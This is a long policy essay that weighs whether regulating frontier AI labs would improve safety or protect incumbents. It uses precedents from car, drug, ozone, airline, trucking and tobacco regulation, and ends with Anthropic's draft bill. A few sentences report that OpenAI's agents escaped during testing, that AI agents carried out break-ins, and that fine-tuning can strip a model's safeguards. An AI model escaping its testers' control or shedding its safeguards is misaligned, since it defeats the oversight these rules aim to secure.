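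Deaths per 100 million miles driven fell from about 18 in 1925 to 5 in 1960, before the law, and from 5.5 in 1966 to about 1.1 in 2014, so the trend alone is weak evidence of the law's effect. Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration compared how often people died in otherwise similar cars with and without each safety device. He estimated in 2015 that safety technology had saved 613,501 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012, more than half through seat belts. That total includes lives saved by devices that carmakers fitted before any rule required them.

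The economist Sam Peltzman made the most famous criticism of car safety rules in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975). Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without the safety devices the law required. Peltzman used death rates from 1947 to 1965 to predict deaths after 1965 without the law, and found that the actual number was about the same. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more accidents. He argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks, which cancelled the benefit.

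Later research mostly supports a weaker version of his claim. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that some drivers did become less careful, but that regulation still saved many lives overall. In a 2003 paper, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav studied state laws requiring seat belt use and found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more careless. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit did find the effect in professional motor racing, where safer cars led to more reckless driving, but not enough to cancel the safety gain.

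Racing drivers may be a better comparison for AI labs than commuters, because racing drivers win by taking risks. The labs in Gan's model also speed up under a safety floor, but this cancels only part of the floor's benefit. Peltzman's argument is therefore a good reason to expect less from a safety floor than engineers promise, but not to expect nothing.

Carmakers also learned to delay rules in court. The government first proposed requiring cars to protect occupants automatically, for example with airbags, in 1969. Front airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s, after years of lawsuits and policy changes.

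### Medicines after 1938 and 1962

In 1937 a Tennessee company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the liquid for safety, and no law required it to. Officials could seize the medicine only because its name, "elixir", implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not.

Competition made this kind of carelessness profitable. Tests cost money and took time, while patients and most doctors couldn't tell a well-tested drug from a badly tested one. Many drug makers had resisted a stronger law since 1933, but Congress passed one in 1938 after the deaths. The law required a company to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. The company could sell the drug after 60 days unless the agency objected.

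The company did not yet have to show that the drug worked. That changed in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. Drug companies fought the 1962 bill, especially its limits on patents and prices, which Congress removed. The final law required companies to prove in well-controlled trials that a drug was effective, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it.

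The agency then reviewed drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged about three in ten ineffective (1,051 of 3,443 products). Companies had been selling these drugs in competition with medicines that worked. After 1962, a firm that ran honest trials no longer had to compete with new drugs whose makers had run none.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the law to 16 a year after it. He found little evidence that the drugs that never appeared were mainly ineffective ones, and concluded that patients lost much more by going without new drugs than they gained by avoiding bad ones.

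Peltzman's numbers overstate the law's effect. The decline had begun before 1962, and it also happened in countries that had not made similar changes to their laws. In a 1978 study, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a sixth of its starting level in the United States and a third in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have roughly matched Britain's, the law cut the number by about half, which is still a large loss. Peltzman also judged drugs mostly by what doctors and patients kept buying, so his method gave little weight to rare disasters like thalidomide.

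Some of the harm from drug regulation came from slow reviews rather than high standards. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews have become much faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster decisions had saved at least 140,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs had taken at most 56,000. An understaffed agency that licensed AI models could do similar harm.

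The drug industry is probably the closest of the four to an AI race, because patents give a large prize to whoever is first. Companies still race each other to market for that prize, but the law requires each to complete its trials before it can sell its drug.

### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. The harm was almost entirely an externality, because it spread over the whole planet and hardly any of it fell on the company that sold the chemical.

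DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in the 1970s to stop making them if evidence showed they were dangerous, but it helped lead the industry's resistance to regulation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, while much of Europe did not. DuPont looked for substitutes, then largely gave up around 1980. The substitutes would cost more, so no customer would buy them as long as any company could sell CFCs.

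DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFCs. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before. A lawsuit was also pushing the American government towards new rules, and the industry preferred a treaty to a law that would bind only American companies. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join.

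Even then DuPont did not want to stop making CFCs completely. In early March 1988 its chairman told three senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts. About three weeks later, after an international panel reported that ozone was thinning well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments strengthened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and industrial countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

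The treaty has since cut the production of ozone-depleting chemicals by about 99 percent. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Enforcement has also held up despite a serious setback. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

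James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that DuPont supported the treaty largely for profit, because it was well placed to sell the substitutes. That is plausible, and DuPont could afford to give up CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue. But the rule made the safer product worth inventing, so the company's motive doesn't count against it. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler raised a stronger objection the same year. They argued that many countries had already been cutting CFCs for their own reasons, and that the first version of the treaty mostly formalized cuts they would have made anyway. This is less convincing for the later, complete phase-out. Many of the substitutes are also powerful greenhouse gases, so governments had to agree in 2016 to reduce those as well.

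### How frontier AI compares

Five conditions helped these rules to work, though no industry had all of them from the start:

| | Can officials measure the harm? | How fast did the technology change? | Who investigates failures? | Was there a safer substitute? | How many firms? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation | Yes, from crashes | Fast in 1926, slower later | The regulator, later an independent board | Better aircraft and better-trained crews | Many |
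| Cars | Yes, from road deaths | Slowly | The regulator, insurers and universities | Belts and stronger designs | A few large ones |
| Medicines | Yes, in trials | Steadily | The regulator | Often an older drug | Many |
| CFCs | Yes, in the atmosphere | Slowly | Scientists outside the industry | Yes, within a few years | Few |
| Frontier AI | Only for smaller incidents | Very fast | Mostly the labs | For some hazards only | Few |

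AI compares worst with other industries on **measurable harm**. Officials can count break-ins by AI agents, but the catastrophe that most worries the labs has never happened, so nobody can check whether a rule has made it less likely. Drug regulators face a milder form of this problem and deal with it through trials before sale. Those trials directly measure whether patients recover or fall ill, while a test of an AI model's hacking skill measures only something related to the danger.

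The ozone treaty offers a partial way round this. Governments signed it before scientists had firmly established what caused the Antarctic hole, and they limited the amount of CFCs each country produced and used, which was easy to count. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power, which Gan's common rule restricts. It's a worse measure, though, because a tonne of CFC does the same damage every year, while labs keep getting more capability from the same chips.

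Rules for a fast-changing technology are harder to write, but still possible. Downs recounts that the board advising President Coolidge in 1925 found that aircraft became obsolete too quickly to be worth stockpiling, and that "no solution proposed at this time can be lasting". Congress passed a fairly general law anyway and left the details to the regulator. AI is a harder case because labs replace their models within months. Amodei complains that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. A lab would produce many generations of models in that time, so an AI regulator could not simply copy the FDA's methods.

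Independent investigation is the condition that AI could meet soonest. The public learned from OpenAI itself that its agents had escaped, and no outside board is permanently responsible for finding out why such incidents happen. Congress could create one without first deciding how safe a model has to be. Such a board can also study near misses, as aviation shows. NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and others since 1976.

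Labs have substitutes for some hazardous practices, such as adding monitoring to a training run, as OpenAI did. But if a model's abilities are themselves the danger, a lab has no equivalent product to offer its customers. DuPont could sell them a different refrigerant, while a lab that holds back its best model can sell only a weaker one. The four industries are therefore better precedents for minimum safety standards than for limits on how fast AI improves. Their rules restricted how firms made a product, what went into it or when they could sell it, and none was designed to limit how fast the product improved.

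The law worked in the potteries even though the district had 180 factories to inspect, so the small number of AI firms may be less of an advantage than it seems.

Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration is about half right. Passengers can't judge the software that flies their plane, and Askell and colleagues point out that AI buyers are in much the same position, so it makes sense for experts to check both flight software and AI. An aviation regulator can also ground an unsafe aircraft whoever built it, and Amodei wants a similar power over AI models.

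The comparison fails because aviation became safe under different conditions. Investigators learned from thousands of crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people and left the industry able to correct its mistakes. An aircraft is also harmless until somebody flies it, so inspectors can wait until a design is ready. But OpenAI's agents escaped during testing, before release, and an AI model can help build its successor while still in the lab. Amodei's later proposals therefore cover training and internal use, but they go beyond any precedent in aviation. In his June essay, he accepted that the comparison might not last, because the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials that can be made into weapons, and might then need stricter control than aircraft.

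## When has regulation protected established firms instead?

Aviation is also the best-known case of regulation that served the regulated firms. The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) decided which airlines could fly between American states and what they could charge, while other officials certified aircraft and pilots. From 1938 to 1976, the CAB admitted no new trunk airlines, the carriers licensed for the busiest routes. People who reject premise 5 on grounds of capture fear that an AI regulator would also end up protecting established firms from new competitors.

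### Why an industry might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler proposed the classic explanation in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists have identified him with the idea of "regulatory capture" ever since, although he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

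Stigler treats regulation as something that industries get from politicians in exchange for votes, campaign money and other help. Industries want it because the government can forbid things, a power no company has over its rivals. In his main example, limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. Refiners still preferred the limits, because a cash subsidy would have attracted new refineries and been shared with them. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control who could enter it.

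Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why voters often don't stop this, even though they greatly outnumber the owners of any industry. Suppose a rule brings five companies $100 million a year between them and costs 100 million customers $1.50 each. The customers lose $150 million, more than the companies gain. But each company gains $20 million, enough to pay for lobbyists even if the other four contribute nothing. A customer who spent an afternoon studying the rule would lose more than $1.50 worth of time.

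Economists call this concentrated benefits and dispersed costs. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* notes that Olson asked a slightly different question, which was how any group gets its members to pay for lobbying that helps them all. Small groups find this easier, and most industries are small groups. An official index of American lobbies from the late 1940s listed 1,247 organisations, of which 825 represented business.

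Olson did not think that business as a whole had unusual power. Business had failed to stop progressive taxes and welfare laws because those questions divided the whole country and drew in other large organisations. An industry is most likely to get its way on matters that nobody else follows closely. Frontier AI has few firms, so they can organise easily, but by 2026 many other people were also following the subject.

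An industry seeking regulation also does better with allies whose motives look purer than its own. Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed federal regulations in the 1970s, expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he compared these companies to bootleggers who sold illegal liquor in places where bars had to close on Sundays. Baptists supported the closing laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws removed their competition for a day.

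The theory explains how such a law passes, but judging whether the law is good requires finding out what it does. The Baptists may be right about alcohol, and DuPont's interest in selling substitutes did not make the ozone treaty a mistake.

### How a rule comes to shut newcomers out

Regulatory capture can begin with a shortage of information rather than bribes. An agency that takes on a technical subject has to learn it from somebody, and the regulated companies usually know the most about it. In 1999, while tobacco companies were fighting in court to keep the FDA from regulating them, an internal presentation at Philip Morris recommended working with regulators on unsettled scientific questions, such as how to measure whether a new product reduces harm. A company that helps define such a test has a better chance of passing it. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned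 Institute of Medicine Report* (2013) describes how Philip Morris then looked for ways to become involved with an expert committee that was advising the FDA on those questions.

Staff also move between agencies and industry. ProMarket (2021) lists jobs after politics among the rewards an industry can offer. The economist Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found in 2012 that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator earned 24 percent less once that senator left office, so clients were evidently paying for access as well as expertise. But the hope of a later job can make officials stricter. Yandle points out that agency lawyers will bring more cases against an industry if doing so raises their lifetime earnings.

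Yandle came to believe that officials writing a rule try to limit their own burdens, including the consequences of mistakes and the work of enforcement. They therefore prefer simple, uniform requirements, which look fair but can affect companies very unequally. If every company must spend $10 million a year on compliance, that takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a company that earns $10 billion and half from one that earns $20 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from Peltzman, the critic of car and drug rules. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small ones, and the bank safety rules of 2010 led many small banks to close or sell.

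A large company can even gain from a rule that raises its own costs, provided that it raises its rivals' costs by more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, model a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. Suppose a rule adds *A* to the dominant firm's average cost per unit and *M* to what each small firm spends on producing one more unit. The small firms produce less, so the price rises. The dominant firm comes out ahead, even without selling more, if

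*A*/*M* < 1 / (1 + *b*/((1 − *m*)*r*)).

Here *m* is the dominant firm's share of the market. When the price rises by 1 percent, buyers cut their purchases by *b* percent and the small firms increase their output by *r* percent. The right-hand side is the fraction of the small firms' extra cost that ends up in the market price.

If the dominant firm has 60 percent of the market, *b* is 0.5 and *r* is 2, that fraction is about 0.62. A rule that costs the small firms $10 a unit then raises the price by $6.15, and the dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than that per unit. If buyers are more sensitive to price and *b* is 2, the price rises by only $2.86, so fewer rules would be worth lobbying for.

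Salop and Scheffman compare raising rivals' costs with a price war, in which the larger firm usually loses more money than the rival it wants to ruin. The strategy can be profitable immediately. Their example is a mandatory product standard that excludes competitors but costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

### Airlines: paying for empty seats

The CAB had no power over flights within a single state, so an airline that flew only within California could set its own fares. This gave critics a good comparison for the fares that the CAB controlled. *Air Transportation Deregulation*, by Bailey, an economist who later served on the CAB, reports the figures that a Senate investigation used in 1975.

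| | Within California | Regulated by the CAB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Route | San Francisco to Los Angeles | Boston to Washington |
| Distance | 338 miles | 399 miles |
| Fare in 1974 | $18.75 | $41.67 |
| Seats in a Boeing 727-200 | 158 (Pacific Southwest) | 121 (American) |
| Average share of seats filled | 60% | 55% |

Passengers on the eastern route paid nearly twice as much per mile. The two routes carried similar numbers of people, and the Federal Aviation Administration found that eastern weather added no cost. The airlines' own trade association could explain only about $6 of the fare gap, which was $20 to $30 on most routes.

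Not all of the difference was profit. On those averages, the Californian aircraft carried about 95 passengers and American's about 67, so American would have collected only about a third more per mile flown. The board set fares by distance but let airlines choose how often to fly, so they competed by adding flights instead of cutting fares, and passengers paid for the empty seats. The airlines gained much less than their customers lost, as Stigler's theory predicts.

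The board also protected passenger airlines from cargo companies. It limited Federal Express to aircraft that could carry no more than 7,500 pounds, while a Boeing 727 could carry 40,000. In 1975 it refused to let the company fly five larger aircraft, so Federal Express had to fly several small planes together on its busiest routes.

Most of the big passenger airlines and their unions opposed reform, but Congress passed it in 1978. The law phased out control of entry by the end of 1981 and control of fares two years later, and the board closed in January 1985. Bailey cites an estimate that fares in 2005 were about 30 percent lower than they would have been under the old formula, a saving of about $28 billion that year.

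When Congress ended price and entry controls on airlines, it left safety regulation with the FAA, and flying went on getting safer. The same distinction is useful for designing AI rules. A government can abolish controls that limit who may compete and still keep safety rules that every competitor must follow.

### Trucking: what a permit was worth

The opening example of tired truck drivers has a real counterpart in the early 1930s, when unemployed people could start a trucking business fairly easily and freight rates fell as more of them did. Supporters of regulation argued that operators were neglecting their equipment and driving for too long. Kafoglis notes in *A Paradox of Regulated Trucking* (1977) that the coalition for regulation consisted of railroads that were losing freight to trucks, large trucking firms, large shippers, and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which already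 regulated the railroads.

The Motor Carrier Act of 1935 let the Interstate Commerce Commission limit drivers' hours, control prices, and decide who could enter the business. Only the power to limit hours was needed to address the safety concern.

Trucking firms already operating could claim a permit, but the ICC demanded such detailed records that it granted fewer than a third of some 89,000 applications, according to the Cato Institute's *Motor Carrier Deregulation*. A new firm had to show that the public needed its service. Existing truckers could object, and the commission seldom approved a newcomer that threatened their finances. Offering a cheaper or better service therefore counted against an applicant, because it would take customers from existing truckers. The ICC did approve over 80 percent of applications, but most covered narrow extensions or new factories that nobody else served.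 By Stigler's figures, the number of carriers in operation fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, while the freight they carried grew enormously.

Anyone else who wanted to enter had to buy a permit from a trucker who already held one. In 1976 Associated Transport auctioned its permits for $20.6 million, after valuing them at $976,000 in its accounts. Kafoglis also lists 43 permits that were sold between 1967 and 1971 for a total of $3,844,100. Their owners had bought them for $776,800 and held them for ten years on average. Some buyers wanted a permit to fill a gap in their routes, but the prices are still a fairly direct measure of what protection from competition was worth.

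Congress loosened the rules in 1980, stating in the new law that the old system had tended to inhibit entry and had led to some anticompetitive pricing. Moore reports in *Trucking Deregulation* that the value of permits fell almost to zero and that the number of licensed carriers had more than doubled by 1990. Rates for full truckloads fell about 25 percent after inflation between 1977 and 1982, although a deep recession at the end of that period probably caused part of the drop. Better evidence comes from the years of regulation, when exempt goods cost 20 to 40 percent less to ship than the same goods under ICC control.

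The limits on drivers' hours survived deregulation. So the safety argument for the 1935 Act had been sound, but firms that wanted less competition had also used it to get limits on new entrants. A "licence" in an AI bill could likewise be a safety rule or a limit on competition. A licence that depends on whether a model passes a safety test would not work like the ICC's permits unless the test itself protected existing labs, but a licence that let officials consider the effect on those labs would.

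### Philip Morris asks for regulation

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco. *Thank You for Regulating* (2014) recounts that Philip Morris, which made Marlboro cigarettes, had already begun to seek FDA regulation. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009. The Washington Times (2009) reported that when President Obama described the law as a step in the fight against tobacco companies, a spokesman for Philip Morris's parent company replied, "It’s important to remember we supported this."

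Philip Morris said the industry lacked national standards and complained of an "unlevel playing field" caused by counterfeit and smuggled cigarettes, according to Convenience Store News' *Philip Morris Affirms Support of FDA Measures*. One of its lawyers also hoped that supporting the legislation would give it a reputation as the most responsible manufacturer. Its competitors suspected another reason, and a spokesman for R.J. Reynolds called the legislation the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades" in Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*.

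The Washington Examiner's *Obama teams with Philip Morris to beat ‘tobacco industry’* reported that Philip Morris had 50.4 percent of the American cigarette market at the end of 2008. Most smaller makers opposed the bill. Limits on advertising hurt companies trying to win customers more than those that already have them. The law also let cigarettes on sale by February 2007 stay on the market without review, while new ones needed clearance from the FDA, which did not clear any until June 2013. Philip Morris kept about half the market for most of the following decade.

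Some of the health groups, the Baptists in this coalition, were unhappy with the bargain. *Compromise or Capitulation* (2009) objects that the law preempted state rules on how companies make and label tobacco products, except those on fire safety. The law also required the FDA to consider whether a new standard was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for smuggled goods, which gave companies grounds for years of lawsuits. If these critics are right, the law protected the market leader from both smaller rivals and strict regulation.

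It is fairly clear that Philip Morris expected to gain from the 2009 law, but less clear that the public lost, because the law also let the FDA demand larger warnings, remove harmful additives and act against misleading words such as "light". The alternative at the time was probably no federal regulation of cigarettes at all, rather than a better law.

### Boeing and the weakening of a good rule

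In the airline and trucking cases, capture produced rules that were too strict for newcomers. It can also make rules too weak for everyone, which may be the greater danger when the rules are meant to ensure safety.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees certify compliance on its behalf. Boeing began choosing and managing these employees itself in 2009. In 2011 it launched the 737 MAX in a hurry, after American Airlines agreed to buy a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. The new engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time.

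Boeing wanted to avoid retraining pilots in simulators. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. Late in development, Boeing made the MCAS software more powerful. The FAA officials responsible for training did not learn of the change, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 killed 346 people.

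In 2020 a House of Representatives committee concluded that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. It also published a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, in which 39 percent of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

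Boeing could deceive the FAA more easily because the agency relied for its checks on people whose careers depended on the company, though the deception does not prove that the agency was captured. Congress responded by requiring the FAA to approve the individuals who do these checks and by forbidding companies to interfere with them. It let delegation continue, since the FAA still lacks the staff to do every check itself. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes would be more independent than Boeing's checkers because the AI lab would not employ them, but someone other than the lab would still need to decide whether they keep their posts.

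### When small firms lose without any capture

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires companies to have a legal ground, such as consent, for using personal data. The large American technology companies had lobbied hard against it, so Stigler's theory hardly explains why it exists, but some of them appear to have benefited from it.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 leading websites, most of which use outside companies for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Within a week of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, taking effect, the sites were using 15 percent fewer outside companies for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small companies, so a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest. Across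 all services, these effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third to the GDPR and find that the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, and developers may have withdrawn some because they could not justify collecting users' data, as the law intended. But the fall in new apps is harder to dismiss, because nobody can tell in advance which will become popular. Janssen and colleagues estimate that consumers eventually lose about a third of the value they get from apps, not counting any benefit from better privacy.

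A rule can entrench large companies even if they fought it, so a more concentrated market after a new law doesn't prove that anyone captured the lawmakers. The effect on small developers is much the same either way, but the people writing the rule need to know the cause, because an honest regulator can fix an unintended side effect by exempting small firms or simplifying the paperwork.

### How often capture happens, and what limits it

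Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his conclusion. He studied the weight limits that states put on trucks in the early 1930s and found that states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two results fit his theory, but an official who cared only about the public would also allow heavier trucks on better roads. He also tested his theory on when states began to license 11 occupations, but admitted that the results were "not robust". An essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article.

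Politicians sometimes favour smaller firms over the largest ones. Under the oil import limits, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they used, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people allege capture much more often than they show it. They want a critic to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interests, and that the industry intended and worked for this shift. The airline and trucking cases come close to meeting this standard. The GDPR case does not meet the requirement of intent, and the tobacco case is hard to settle because health experts disagreed about what the public interest required.

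Carpenter's research on the FDA shows that older drug companies can get faster approvals because reviewers know them and have less reason to doubt them, even if nobody has influenced the agency. To a new company, this would look just like regulatory capture.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation. Under weak capture, regulation does less good than it should but still more good than harm. Strong capture is a reason to abolish an agency, and Congress did abolish the CAB. The FAA's failure over the 737 MAX was at most weak capture, and hardly anyone concluded that manufacturers should certify their aircraft without a regulator.

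Their book describes several safeguards. Texas pays for an independent office that argues for consumers when the state regulates insurance, partly making up for customers' lack of a lobby. A separate White House office reviews the costs and benefits of major federal rules, so an industry has to persuade more than one set of officials. Agencies can also seek advice from experts outside the industry. None is foolproof, since an industry can lobby the reviewers too, and outside experts on AI often hope to work for a lab.

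Stigler thought it useless to preach to regulators and wanted to change their political incentives instead. The end of the CAB suggests that persuasion can achieve more than he expected. Economists had published the Californian fares by 1965, a senator publicised them in 1975, and in 1977 the president appointed Alfred Kahn, an economist who favoured competition, to run the board. Kahn began to relax its rules before Congress voted. As Bailey notes, the capture theory explains why the board kept new airlines out but not why the government closed it. Still, the reform came 40 years after the board was created. An AI law could avoid depending on a reformer like Kahn by including an expiry date, after which Congress would have to vote again to keep the law.

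## Are AI companies asking for rules that favour them?

Philip Morris backed a law that burdened its smaller competitors more than itself, and David Sacks accuses Anthropic of trying to do the same. On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his proposal for legislation, Sacks called it obvious "regulatory capture". In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

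In September, Vice President JD Vance described AI companies as begging for regulation, and he was suspicious of the request itself. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company had said which of its models would arrive later as a result. That complaint is now somewhat weaker, because Anthropic has since postponed training its next models by six weeks.

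Karpf makes a different objection. He wants AI companies regulated, but thinks the leading company should not design its own oversight. In his view, Amodei asks only for rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as a requirement that every lab adopt the tests and audits Anthropic already performs. Congress should write a rule that covers fewer companies if Sacks is right, but should ignore Anthropic's draft and perhaps write a stricter rule if Karpf is right.

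### What compliance costs

A rule that costs every developer $10 million a year takes 0.02 percent of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in annual sales, but half the revenue of one with $20 million. The smaller company would probably have to close or sell itself.

An exemption for small companies changes this. The main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A $10 million cost would be less than 2 percent of revenue for any company covered, and the company with $20 million would pay nothing. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that Amodei cites both laws as examples of sparing small developers, but that start-ups dispute this. One possible reason is that a large customer may demand the same paperwork from all its suppliers, including those the law exempts.

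The exemption also discourages growth near the boundary. A company with a 10% profit margin would earn about $50 million on sales of $499 million. If its sales grew to $550 million, it would earn $55 million before the new costs and $45 million after them. Lawmakers could avoid this by phasing in the duties.

Other thresholds measure the model instead of the company. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress used a threshold of 10^25 calculations. Sacks objects that this is about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his first reaction to the bill, in which he wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that it would "eventually" cover most of Silicon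 Valley.

He has a point, because a fixed amount of computing gets cheaper every year. If the price halves every two years, a training run that costs $20 million today will cost $5 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it. A threshold that covers only the leaders now could cover ordinary start-ups later unless someone keeps raising it.

Lawmakers can also combine the two kinds of threshold. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations and spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Analyzing SB 27*, 2026). For the smallest such developer, $10 million is 1 percent of its research spending. The bill's limits on research would cost these developers far more than its paperwork would, but a start-up would be exempt from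 both.

So Congress could largely answer the fixed-cost objection by setting the right threshold. That might not satisfy Sacks, who said in September that product liability, rather than an approval system, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

### Where thresholds fail

Sacks's remark about custom models raises a harder problem, because some costs recur with every model. Many businesses use fine-tuned models, which are finished models adapted with a little more training. If each model needed a $1 million assessment, a lab with five models would pay $5 million, while a small firm that fine-tuned 200 models for its clients would pay $200 million.

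A rule can avoid this by putting the duty on whoever trained the original model. The European Commission's guidelines do roughly that. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

But fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, and it takes only a tiny fraction of the computing needed to build the model. A threshold high enough to exempt the harmless firms will therefore exempt a dangerous one too. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long warned about small models that anyone can download and customise. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill, arguing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered.

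Open-weight models are the hardest case. Their developer can test them before release, but can't monitor how people use them or take them back. A law that required continuous monitoring or a working off switch would effectively ban them. Anthropic would lose nothing directly, because it has never released an open-weight model, while some of its competitors would lose an important product. In Salop and Scheffman's condition for when a company profits from raising its rivals' costs, Anthropic's own cost would be zero.

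Anthropic's conduct has added to the suspicion. In July 2026 Nvidia organised an open letter against restricting open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic was the only major lab that did not sign, according to Masnick (2026). Masnick accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban on open-weight models while wanting to forbid everything that makes them good. This is probably the most plausible form of the regulatory capture charge.

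Still, nobody can recall a downloaded model, which is also a good safety reason to test it more carefully before release. Nvidia has its own interest here, since it sells chips to the people who run these models. A fair rule would require tests for specific dangers, including what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards, without requiring open-weight developers to do things that only a company with a closed model can do.

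### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Anthropic also turned its ideas into a draft bill, which it shared with a small number of congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026.

If Anthropic wanted rules that crushed its smaller competitors, the draft should have been strict. Sacks did complain about whom it covered, but safety advocates complained that it was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, the bill that grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's GAAIA draft. He and the critics he quotes object to four things:

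- **Evaluators.** Outside evaluators would assess each lab, but they could certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act would require them to have a licence.
- **Blocking a model.** The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model alone.
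- **State laws.** The bill would override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- **Updates.** The department could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

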